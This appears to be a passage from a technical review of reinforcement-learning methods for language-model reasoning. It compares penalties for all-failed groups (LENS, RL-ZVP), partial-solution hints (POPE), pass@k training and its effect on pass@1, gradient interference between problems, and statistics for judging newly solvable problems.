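A correct attempt keeps its reward of 1, while a wrong one with probability π gets −π/(D−π) instead of 0. With D = 0.5, a confident error with a probability of 40% gets −0.4/0.1 = −4, and an unconfident error with a probability of 5% gets −0.05/0.45 ≈ −0.11, about one thirty-sixth as much.

The version used in training differs from this derivation. The probability of a long answer is almost 0, so Feng and colleagues replace it with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An all-failed group has no correct attempt from which to estimate D, so they set D to twice the highest of these means in the group. They also divide the penalty by the group size, subtract the group's average, and multiply the result by 0.25 because they regard confidence as a weaker signal than correctness.

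If half of a group of 16 wrong attempts have a mean token probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, D is 1.8. The confident errors get −1/16 = −0.063 and the unconfident ones −0.031. After the last two steps, the advantages are −0.004 and +0.004, so training makes the less confident errors more likely, although they are just as wrong. Both advantages are also tiny compared with the 3.87 that GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16, which is about 1,000 times as large.

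Feng and colleagues trained two models on MATH and part of the DAPO problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and averaged the results of two runs. On the MATH test set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.6% on pass@1 with their method versus 54.1% with GRPO, and 75.3% versus 72.7% on pass@16. Qwen-2.5-3B-Base scored 68.6% versus 67.1% on pass@1 and 84.4% versus 82.7% on pass@16.

In an ablation on Llama with a different training set, GRPO scored 56.9% on pass@1. Changing only the all-failed groups raised this to 58.1%, changing only the mixed groups raised it to 57.4%, and changing both raised it to 58.6%. Changing the all-failed groups raised pass@16 by 0.6 points. Each setting was run only once, and gains this small could partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. All-failed groups were still common enough to matter, making up nearly 45% of all groups early in GRPO training and about 35%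 at the end.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, vary the penalty from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups and changes both kinds of uniform group. If H is the entropy of the model's prediction at a token, the advantage of that token is

- α·H when every attempt in the group is correct;
- −α·(H_max − H) when every attempt is wrong, where H_max is the highest entropy in that attempt.

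Le and colleagues aim to penalize high-entropy tokens in wrong attempts less, so that the model can still start the same line of reasoning but finish it differently. With α = 0.1 and H_max = 2, the highest-entropy token gets no penalty, and a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.19.

RL-ZVP gives its largest penalties to near-certain tokens, where the softmax makes penalties least effective. A penalty of 0.19 on a token with 99% probability lowers its logit by only about 0.002, so RL-ZVP is gentler than its advantages suggest. But the formula is sensitive to outliers, because a single uncertain token raises the penalty on every other token in the attempt. Le and colleagues found that the most uncertain fifth of tokens often had entropies between 2 and 10 early in training. When the highest entropy in an attempt, H_max, is 10, a near-certain token gets an advantage of almost −1.

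The table compares the methods on the group of 16 wrong attempts from the LENS example.

| Method | Confident error | Unconfident error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 |
| NGRPO | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| LENS | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| RL-ZVP | between −α·H_max and 0, by token | between −α·H_max and 0, by token |

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on the DAPO problems, then tested both on six mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per question. Average single-attempt accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with GRPO for the smaller model and 5.2 points higher for the larger. Pass@8 was 4.6 and 4.0 points higher, respectively.

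They also compared RL-ZVP with two methods that avoid uniform groups: DAPO's dynamic sampling, and GRESO, which predicts such groups from past results and skips them. With the same number of sampled attempts, RL-ZVP was 19 points more accurate on the larger model. That gap exaggerates its advantage, because the filtering methods made far fewer updates and mostly scored below plain GRPO. When the filtering methods used three to five times as many attempts to match RL-ZVP's number of updates, RL-ZVP still led by 5.5 points on the larger model and 1.0 on the smaller.

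All-failed groups alone contributed much less. On three benchmarks with the smaller model, accuracy averaged 46.8% with GRPO and 49.9% with full RL-ZVP. It averaged 47.3% when RL-ZVP used only the all-failed groups and 47.8% when it used only the all-correct ones. Using both kinds improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, which could be a real interaction or noise.

Replacing the entropy weights with plain +1 and −1 brought accuracy back to 46.9%. Le and colleagues conclude that entropy weighting is essential, but this change also made most of the advantages larger, so it does not separate the effect of their size from the effect of their pattern. Accuracy was 49.9% at α = 0.1, but 46.8% at 0.05 and 45.8% at 0.3, so the choice of α can decide whether RL-ZVP beats GRPO.

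### What a penalty can convey

When every attempt in a group fails, we learn only that those particular answers were wrong. Suppose the model's chance p of solving a problem is exactly 0, so every attempt gets the same penalty. The gradient of log π averages to zero over all the attempts the model could make, so a uniform penalty has no average effect. Individual updates still change the model, but those changes are noise.

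If p is small but not 0, penalizing wrong attempts raises p on average. The average push is proportional to p(1−p), but the size of each penalty does not shrink with p. At p = 0.001, the useful part is about a thousandth of each penalty's size. If the gradients of different attempts are unrelated and similar in size, it takes roughly 1/p², or a million, failed attempts for the useful part to stand out from the noise. The model would produce its first success after about 1/p, or a thousand, attempts, so on a single problem, waiting for a success is far more efficient than learning from failures.

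Penalties can still help if the same mistakes occur on many problems. A model might leave answers unfinished, or stick with the first approach it tries. Penalising these habits on a problem it cannot solve could improve its answers to problems it can solve. This would fit the results for NGRPO, LENS and RL-ZVP, which improved scores on test benchmarks where the models already had some success. Those scores do not show that the models began to solve any training problem on which every attempt had previously failed.

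### Weighting or auxiliary reward?

LENS and RL-ZVP need no outside judge, and their inventors present them as better uses of the checker's right-or-wrong verdict. On this view, confidence and entropy only set how strongly the model learns from that verdict. LENS has the stronger case, because its penalty follows from maximising the likelihood of the checker's verdicts. The penalty applies only when the model makes mistakes, and Feng and colleagues prove that a model which splits its probability correctly is a stationary point of the likelihood, so the penalty does not pull an ideal model away from right answers.

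On the other view, these terms are auxiliary rewards. All attempts in an all-failed group get the same mark, so any difference between their advantages must come from something else. LENS uses the model's own confidence, and Feng and colleagues derive its objective as the success probability minus a confidence penalty. Even if the model can never solve a problem, LENS still trains it to spread its probability more evenly. An entropy bonus has a similar aim. When Qu and colleagues added one on their hard problems, along with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, entropy grew uncontrollably and the model solved hardly any more problems than with ordinary training.

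The second reading seems right for LENS in all-failed groups, since the method raises the probability of some wrong answers because the model was less sure of them. The derivation does not support this increase, which comes from subtracting the group's average. The likelihood alone would penalise every wrong attempt. RL-ZVP is closer to a weighting, because it never gives a wrong attempt a positive advantage. NGRPO uses only the correctness rewards.

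LENS at least avoids the main danger of auxiliary rewards in GRPO. It does not divide by the standard deviation in all-failed groups, so a small difference in confidence stays small. In mixed groups, it divides the penalties by the group size, so every wrong attempt still scores below the average.

### Four methods on a task with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a task where the model never succeeded. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, which was too hard for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared four methods:

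- GRPO without division by the standard deviation;
- VinePPO, which scores each step by sampling completions from before and after it;
- progress rewards, which score steps by how much they help a second model finish;
- best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains for at least one success in N attempts, much as pass@k training does.

None of the four methods ever solved the task. All of them could learn a version with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failures. VinePPO's step scores were all zero because no completion succeeded from any point. For the progress rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh used a second model that solved the task 65% or 85% of the time. At least about half of the steps then got a non-zero advantage, but the model being trained ended up repeating characters.

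Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also led the model to output repeated characters, on a version of the task with five branches of five nodes that GRPO could learn. The method's penalties grow when the failure rate is close to 1, and Prakash and Buvanesh blame the large negative gradients. The study did not test NGRPO, LENS or RL-ZVP, but it shows that a method can provide plenty of training signal without the model learning anything useful.

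Changing the training data worked. When half the training problems had five branches of five nodes, GRPO also learned the ten-branch task. Mixing in graphs with two long branches, or with five very short ones, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on larger graphs. Including all the sizes together worked, so a developer does not have to guess the right difficulty.

This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, who found that easier mathematics problems held back progress on hard ones. The results probably differ because of how closely the easy and hard problems are related. A model trained only on five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones, so both sizes call for the same procedure. When Qu and colleagues paired one hard mathematics problem with one easy one in a small test, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than an equally easy, closely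 related one.

### Starting from part of a solution

Another way to get a success is to give the model part of a solution. POPE, a method from Qu and colleagues, presents a hard problem along with the opening of a written solution and tells the model to continue from there. It uses the shortest opening that lets the model, before training, succeed at least once. Half of the training problems include this help. The model trains only on its own continuation, so it isn't trained to copy the written text.

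They tested the models on the hard problems used in training, without help and with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same mixture with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

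In the second row, ordinary training without help raised the model's pass@1 more than twentyfold. The model had failed each of these problems 128 times, but it solved some of them when tested again. At the average p of 0.57%, it would fail a problem 128 times in a row almost half the time. About one in 22 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is enough to start learning. The pass@16 of 32.9% is hard to reconcile with the model earning any reward on only 6% of hard problems during ordinary training, though the longer answers allowed in this test may explain part of the difference.

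In training on the hard problems alone, POPE added only 2 points to pass@1 on those problems, but nearly 10 to pass@16. When the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems, ordinary training made little progress on the hard ones, and POPE made a larger difference. The gains carried over to new problems. On HMMT 2025, another competition, pass@1 was 37.8% with POPE and 31.0% with ordinary training on the hard problems alone.

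Qu and colleagues suggest that skills transfer from problems where the model gets help because it often revisits the given steps and so practises reasoning it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any of the given text. It then solved more problems with help and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

Beliaev adjusts the length of the opening during training to keep the success rate near 50%, then withdraws it over the last fifth of the run. The training problems came with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B reached a pass@1 of 48.2% on new problems of the same difficulty, compared with 30.1% for GRPO and 36.2% for openings of fixed length on the same computing budget. The budget excludes the initial sampling used to measure difficulty, and GRPO had only enough for one pass through the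 data, so the comparison is weak evidence of what GRPO could do in a longer run.

After training, the model solved about 17% of the problems it had originally failed on all 16 attempts, this time with a single attempt and no help. Beliaev gives no corresponding figure for GRPO, and 16 failures are only weak evidence that the original model could not solve a problem.

Both methods require that someone has already solved the problem. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead uses guidance from a teacher model when every attempt in a group fails, but the teacher must know more than the student. Giving the model the opening of a solution also helps only if it can finish the rest. Qu and colleagues expect that a model lacking the necessary knowledge may have to train on the solution itself, even though imitating full solutions worked badly in their experiments.

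## What does pass@k training gain, and what does it cost on the first attempt?

Training on pass@k usually raises pass@k, but its effect on pass@1 is harder to predict. Some models get worse at answering in a single attempt, while others improve much more than they would with ordinary training. Pass@1 matters because many users see only one answer, and many tasks have no checker to pick the best of several.

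### PKPO on mathematics and code

Walder and Karkhanis tested PKPO on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 16 attempts per problem and repeated each run with three random seeds. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of MATH. For code, they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, both sets of short programming exercises. The table compares ordinary pass@1 training, PKPO with k = 8, and training with an entropy bonus. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, in percent.

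| Model and task | Ordinary | PKPO, k = 8 | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 15.9, 35.0 | 14.2, 40.7 | 14.5, 36.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2, 42.6 | 20.7, 48.4 | 20.9, 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2, 56.8 | 48.6, 61.9 | 48.5, 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | 19.8, 42.0 | 17.9, 52.8 | 18.1, 46.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7, 61.0 | 35.8, 71.9 | 35.9, 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4, 72.8 | 63.6, 79.3 | 63.9, 74.3 |

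In all six comparisons with ordinary training, PKPO scored 5 to 11 points higher on pass@16 and 1.5 to 4 points lower on pass@1. For Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the pass@1 difference is only about twice its standard error, but lower scores in all six comparisons are unlikely to be chance. The tables don't include scores for the untrained models, so PKPO may still have raised pass@1 above its level before training.

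With a smaller k, pass@1 falls less and pass@16 rises less. With k = 2, Gemma 2 9B scored 21.5% on pass@1 and 45.3% on pass@16 on MATH, about halfway between the other two settings. With k = 16, PKPO becomes the lone-success rule, and both scores were lower than with k = 8. Pass@16 was 3 to 6 points lower, even though this setting trains on it directly. The harm from the sparse signal probably outweighed the benefit of the better-matched objective.

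The scores for Llama 3.1 on code are inconsistent. Under ordinary training, pass@1 is 67.38% and pass@2 is 67.45%. Each further attempt can raise the score by at most as much as the one before it, so pass@16 should be no higher than about 68.4%, but the reported figure is 72.8%. The scores for different k may come from separate samples or checkpoints, in which case small differences between them mean little.

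### Tasks on which ordinary training stalls

On the easier public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, PKPO led to a higher pass@1 than ordinary training. When progress stopped under ordinary training, Gemma 2 9B had solved only 12% of the training tasks at least once, compared with 84% under PKPO with k = 8. On held-out tasks, its pass@1 was 2.0% after ordinary training and 26.7% after PKPO, and its pass@16 was 8.2% and 44.5%, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B had a pass@1 of 3.3% after ordinary training and 29.7% after PKPO.

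Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration. The low weight on solved tasks probably helps too. When eight of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 0.53 under their version of ordinary training but less than 0.001 under PKPO with k = 8. Tasks the model has learned therefore almost stop affecting the update, and the remaining tasks have more influence on it. But Qu and colleagues found that pass@k training did not overcome interference between easy and hard mathematics problems.

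Chen and colleagues found a similar result with text mazes. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.4% on pass@1 for 9×9 mazes and 33.0% on pass@k, measured with 32 attempts. It therefore solved about a third of the mazes almost every time and the rest almost never. After the analytical version of Pass@k Training, the model scored 94.6% and 100%, respectively. Averaged over eight maze sizes, including three larger than any in training, pass@1 was 13.9% with ordinary training and 47.7% with Pass@k Training.

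The noisier versions of Pass@k Training scored far lower. Full sampling averaged 12.7% on pass@1 and bootstrap sampling 16.8%, although both optimize the same objective. A gap this wide suggests that results depend heavily on whether a run gets past its plateau before training ends. The objective may make this more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Comparison with entropy bonuses and MaxRL

Pass@k training keeps a model's answers more varied, which is also the purpose of an entropy bonus. In the six comparisons on mathematics and code, the bonus lowered pass@1 about as much as PKPO did but raised pass@16 only a fifth to two fifths as much. These comparisons favour the bonus, because Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths for each model and task and reported the best. On ARC-AGI-1, the bonus raised pass@1 only to 4% for Gemma 2 9B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

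Chen and colleagues tried three strengths of entropy bonus on their mazes. The strongest made the model collapse, while the weaker two performed worse than pass@k training and got worse as training went on. The bonus pushes the model to spread its probability even on problems it already solves, whereas pass@k training only weakens the pressure to concentrate on one answer.

Entropy worked better for choosing each problem's objective. Chen and colleagues ranked problems by the average entropy of the model's attempts, then used pass@1 advantages for the higher-entropy half and pass@k advantages for the lower-entropy half. On their logic puzzles, this scored higher on both pass@1 and pass@k than using either objective alone.

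MaxRL, which trains on log p, is a stronger competitor. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, it beat PKPO at every k on mazes and GSM8K, including pass@16, which PKPO was trained to maximize. In larger runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it also beat PKPO at every k tested on AIME 2025 and the harder BeyondAIME. These comparisons come from MaxRL's inventors, and some of the gap may be due to the flaw that Takashiro and colleagues found in PKPO's baselines.

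### Pass@k first, pass@1 afterwards

If pass@k training helps a model find solutions and pass@1 training makes it use them reliably, a developer could train with pass@k first and then switch to pass@1. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis lowered k from 8 to 1 after step 1,500, and pass@1 began to climb faster at that point. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they measured.

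Chen and colleagues tested two separate stages on more models. Their puzzles come from Enigmata, which has 36 types of puzzle in seven categories. The mathematics scores are averages over two years of AIME and two sets of olympiad problems. The last row covers questions with images. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@k, measured with eight attempts.

| Model and test | Pass@1 only | Pass@k only | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
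|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9, 21.3 | 17.9, 29.8 | 30.8, 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2, 56.0 | 44.5, 57.4 | 46.8, 57.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, puzzles | 11.1, 13.0 | 11.5, 14.1 | 12.3, 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 8.7, 11.1 | 9.9, 13.0 | 10.8, 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 5.1, 10.9 | 5.0, 15.4 | 5.5, 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.0, 12.5 | 3.0, 17.0 | 3.3, 13.3 |
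| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 21.2, 48.7 | 20.9, 52.9 | 24.2, 52.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 28.8, 57.6 | 29.0, 60.9 | 31.4, 58.6 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 63.7, 78.9 | 63.0, 80.0 | 64.4, 80.7 |

The two-stage model has the highest pass@1 in every row, though often by a small margin. In mathematics, the second stage always lost some of the pass@k gained in the first, from 0.7 points for the 1.5B model to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. All four models still ended with higher pass@k than ordinary training produced.

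Much of the largest gain, 18 points for Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles, came from Crypto, a category of code-breaking puzzles. Pass@1 on Crypto was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The overall scores imply that Crypto makes up roughly 8% of the test, so it accounts for seven or eight of the 18 points. Without it, the model's pass@1 would still have risen from about 14% to about 25%, with large gains on arithmetic and search puzzles.

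Crypto does not require pass@k training, since the 32B model reached 95.8% on it with ordinary training alone. That model's overall gain from the two stages was only 1.6 points. The smaller model seems to have been stuck on a skill that it could learn once it got started. With only one run per setting, we don't know how often ordinary training would also have got it started.

Chen and colleagues also do not show that the models trained for equal numbers of steps, and they do not report a comparison with pass@1 training followed by an equally long second stage of pass@1 training. Repeating both stages raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 24.2% to 25.7% on pass@1 and from 52.2% to 54.7% on pass@k, so extra training can help by itself. On the mazes, however, ordinary training had already levelled off, so extra steps are less likely to explain the whole gain.

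A second stage can also last too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that extending ordinary training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A problem the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so more training on it can hardly raise that score but can still make the model's answers less varied. A developer who wants to keep the first stage's gains should therefore stop the second stage when pass@1 levels off.

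### Why helping hard problems can lower the average

Since the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction for any single problem, a loss in pass@1 must come from combining problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the parameters that all problems share. An update that raises the success probability of one problem can lower that of another, an effect the paper calls negative interference.

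Let ∇J₁ be the gradient of average pass@1 and ∇J_k the gradient of average pass@k. Each problem x has an *agreement score*,

a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁,

which is positive if getting better at that problem also raises the average. The pass@k gradient is the average of w(x)·∇p(x), where w(x) is the familiar multiplier k(1−p)^(k−1). Its inner product with the pass@1 gradient is therefore

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = mean of w(x)·a(x) = (mean of w) · |∇J₁|² + cov(w, a).

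If the result is negative, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. The first term on the right cannot be negative, so this requires a covariance that is negative and larger in magnitude than that term. This happens when improving on the problems with the largest multipliers lowers the average.

Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter model and two problems that look almost identical to the model but have opposite answers. The model solves the easy one 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Their agreement scores are about +0.002 and −0.001, so the plain average is positive. With k = 10, the multipliers are 0.0000002 for the easy problem and 3.9 for the hard one, so the hard problem alone determines the direction of the update. One large step raised pass@10 from 83% to 95% and lowered pass@1 from 48% to 46%. These figures imply that the success rate rose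 to about 21% on the hard problem and fell to about 71% on the easy one.

A larger k makes such a conflict more likely because it widens the gap between the multipliers of hard and easy problems. Barakat and colleagues prove that a conflict must appear above some value of k if all the problems with clearly negative agreement are harder than all the others. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold. They also prove that if no two problems interfere negatively, the gradients do not conflict at any k.

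One study looked for gradient conflict in real models by measuring gradients in the final layer of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on MATH problems. For the 8B model, it kept 86 hard problems (success rates below 10%) and 464 easy ones (above 85%). The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores. Average agreement was positive when all problems were weighted equally, but negative when they were weighted by the pass@k multipliers.

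This choice of problems makes conflict easier to find because it leaves out problems of medium difficulty, so the average direction comes almost entirely from easy ones. The reported multipliers also match k = 32, far above the values of 4 or 8 that developers typically use in training.

### Five runs on MATH

Barakat and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs with 2,000 MATH problems each. They updated only a small set of added parameters. At each checkpoint, they sampled 32 attempts at each of 500 held-out problems and measured the cosine between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means they conflict.

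| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. Pass@1 ended lower than it was before training, which did not happen in the PKPO results. The cosine turned negative early and mostly kept falling, as the theory predicts.

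The experiment has no pass@1 training run for comparison. This model had already undergone extensive mathematics training, and ordinary training with the same settings might also have lowered its score. The negative cosine is good evidence that the objective contributed to the drop, but it does not show how much of the 2.40 points the objective caused.

### When the first attempt suffers

Pass@k training can end up behind on pass@1 in two ways. The model may improve more slowly because the update gives little weight to problems of moderate difficulty, where pass@1 could still rise a lot. This can happen without interference, and it could explain the whole loss in the PKPO tables. Alternatively, the update may lower pass@1, as it did in the five runs.

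Both are more likely when a model already solves many of its training problems, because the success probabilities, and therefore the multipliers, then vary widely. Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct are examples, both with pass@1 above 50%. If nearly every problem is hard, the multipliers are almost equal. For success probabilities between 0.01 and 0.03, they range only from 7.5 to 6.5 at k = 8, so the covariance can be only slightly negative. This is consistent with the results on ARC-AGI-1, the mazes and the 7B model's puzzles, where pass@k training also raised pass@1.

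The pattern is not exact. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a pass@1 of about 29% on mathematics with either objective, and the 32B model's pass@1 on puzzles fell by less than a percentage point even though it solved almost half of them. How strongly the problems interfere with each other also matters, and success rates alone do not measure that.

Some problems that are hard at the start of training will eventually become easy for the model, which is a reason to lower k during training. At k = 1, all multipliers are equal and the update follows the pass@1 gradient, so it no longer conflicts with pass@1, but the earlier gains in pass@k may shrink. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training shifts probability between solution strategies shared by many problems. It proves that once these strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success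 rate on some problem. The paper also derives a constrained update that gives the best available trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k.

Checking for interference could help a developer decide when to switch. In the five runs, the average cosine was already negative at step 125, when pass@1 had fallen by only 0.3 points. Barakat and colleagues recommend checking whether the hard problems have negative agreement scores, raising k cautiously, and limiting the weight of problems that interfere. They did not test whether following these recommendations preserves pass@1.

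A check for negative interference also has to account for how much weight pass@k training gives each problem. For a 1.5B coding model, 5.6% of HumanEval problem pairs showed negative interference, but in the five strongest cases the model solved both problems most of the time. Pass@k training gives such problems little weight, so these pairs are weak evidence about whether it would lower pass@1.

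### Training on the gap between pass@k and pass@1

Another way to turn pass@k into pass@1 is to train directly on the problems where the two differ. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, propose a method called GapFT, which uses supervised training on the model's own correct answers instead of reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each problem once by always choosing its most likely next token, then makes eight sampled attempts.
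2. GapFT selects the problems where the single answer was wrong but at least one of the eight attempts was right.
3. The model trains on one correct attempt at each of these problems.

On two tests of logical reasoning, GapFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's single-answer accuracy from 50.3% to 62.6% and from 55.4% to 70.7%. Training on the same number of correct answers, drawn from all the problems the model had solved, raised it to 60.3% and 69.1%. Mistral-7B gained about 5 points on each test. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, because with eight attempts it solved very few of the problems it had missed with a single answer.

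These tests are multiple-choice, so it is easy to recover a problem by luck. With four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time. The stored answers were also only option letters, so the model was learning answers rather than reasoning.

The experiment on MATH avoids this problem because the model trained on full solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 66.1%, compared with 64.1% when correct answers were selected at random, though the difference between the two methods could be chance. Liu and colleagues break down this 3.3-point gain by how the original model had done on each test problem. Problems it had solved only by repeated sampling added about 7 points, and problems it had missed in all eight attempts added 0.9. New mistakes on problems it used to get right took away 4.6.

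In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the problems that the model first solved on its fifth to eighth attempt contributed least. They brought no clear net gain, because training on them displaced easier problems that helped the model keep what it already knew. Using the answer key to choose problems the model had failed, whether or not it had ever solved them, gave accuracy 7 to 9 points below GapFT. Pass@k training should leave more problems in the gap for GapFT to use, but Liu and colleagues started from standard instruction-tuned models and did not compare GapFT with a second stage of pass@1 training.

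## How can one tell a wider set of solvable problems from more varied sampling?

In the PKPO experiments on mathematics and code, pass@16 rose while pass@1 fell. The models may have learned to solve new problems, or they may have spread their attempts over a wider range of answers and so found rare solutions they could already produce. These two scores cannot distinguish the explanations, because both depend only on how success probability is distributed over the problems.

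### One problem and two problems

For one problem and independent attempts, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Two models with the same p have the same pass@k at every k, even if one model's wrong answers are all the same and the other's are all different. More varied sampling raises pass@k on a problem only if it raises p, and then pass@1 on that problem rises too.

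A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so it can rise without a rise in pass@1 only if p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, goes up on some problems and down on others.

| | p, first problem | p, second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0 | 49% | 50% |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 45% | 91% |

The model gets worse at the first problem but still solves it within 16 attempts almost every time. Its chance of solving the second within 16 attempts rises from 0% to 81%.

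Whether the second problem counts as newly solved depends on the budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. If it had started at p = 0.001, the scores before training would have been almost the same, at 49% and 51%, but 1,024 attempts would already have solved it 64% of the time.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems with p of at least τ. In the example, Cover@0.05 rises from 50% to 100% and Cover@0.9 falls from 50% to 0. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1−τ)^(k−1), the same expression that multiplies the gradient in pass@k training. At k = 16, 97% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2, so the drop in p on the first problem barely lowers pass@16.

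### Three claims

"The model solves more problems" can mean any of three things:

1. **Higher p on problems already solvable.** The base model solves the problem within the stated budget, and the trained model solves it more often. *Sharpening*, which concentrates probability on answers the base model already produced, has this effect.
2. **New problems within a fixed budget.** Given n attempts each, the trained model solves the problem and the base model does not.
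3. **Solutions beyond the base model's reach.** The base model would not produce a correct solution at any budget that anyone could realistically afford.

For the second claim, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the problems accessible to a model, where p exceeds a chosen threshold, from the observed *solvable set*, the problems with at least one correct attempt out of n. It sorts problems into those solved by both models, only by the trained one, only by the base model, or by neither. These counts can reveal changes that the total hides. On one part of the LiveBench benchmark, a trained 7B model and its base each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were solved by both.

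Authors sometimes word the second claim like the third. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels a problem "Beyond" if the model does not solve it within 256 attempts, judged over three random seeds. It fairly describes pass@256 as an empirical proxy for the limit of a model's reasoning, but a model with a success probability of p = 0.005 per attempt would still fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time.

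The third claim also needs a stated budget, because p is never strictly zero. The softmax function gives every finite text some probability, including every correct solution. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−301, so nobody will ever sample it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Some sampling methods discard the least likely tokens, which sets their probability to exactly zero, but these zeros disappear when the sampling settings change.

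Computing the base model's probability for one of the trained model's solutions does not settle the third claim either. Yue and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. A perplexity of 1.2 is low, but over 1,000 tokens it means a probability of about 10^−79. Any particular long answer is that improbable, whereas p is the combined probability of all the correct ones. Low perplexity is evidence that the steps are ordinary for the base model, but we can't infer from it how many attempts the model would need.

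### How many attempts are enough?

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n. A 95% chance of at least one success therefore requires ln(0.05)/ln(1−p) attempts, or roughly 3/p when p is small. For p = 0.001, that is about 3,000 attempts.

If n attempts all fail, the same arithmetic gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

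| Attempts | Upper bound on p if all fail | Chance of solving a problem with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 2% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 64% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | 98% |
| 16,384 | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

Chance alone can make problems look newly solvable. Suppose training changes nothing, and both the base model and the trained model have a probability p = 0.001 of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, each model solves about 64 problems, including about 23 that the other misses. Someone who counted only the trained model's gains would report about 23 newly solvable problems.

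New attempts help separate real changes from luck. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined 22 problems that a base model solved at least once in 256 attempts but its trained version, ProRL-1.5B, did not. With 4,352 attempts per problem, ProRL solved nine of the 22 problems at least once.

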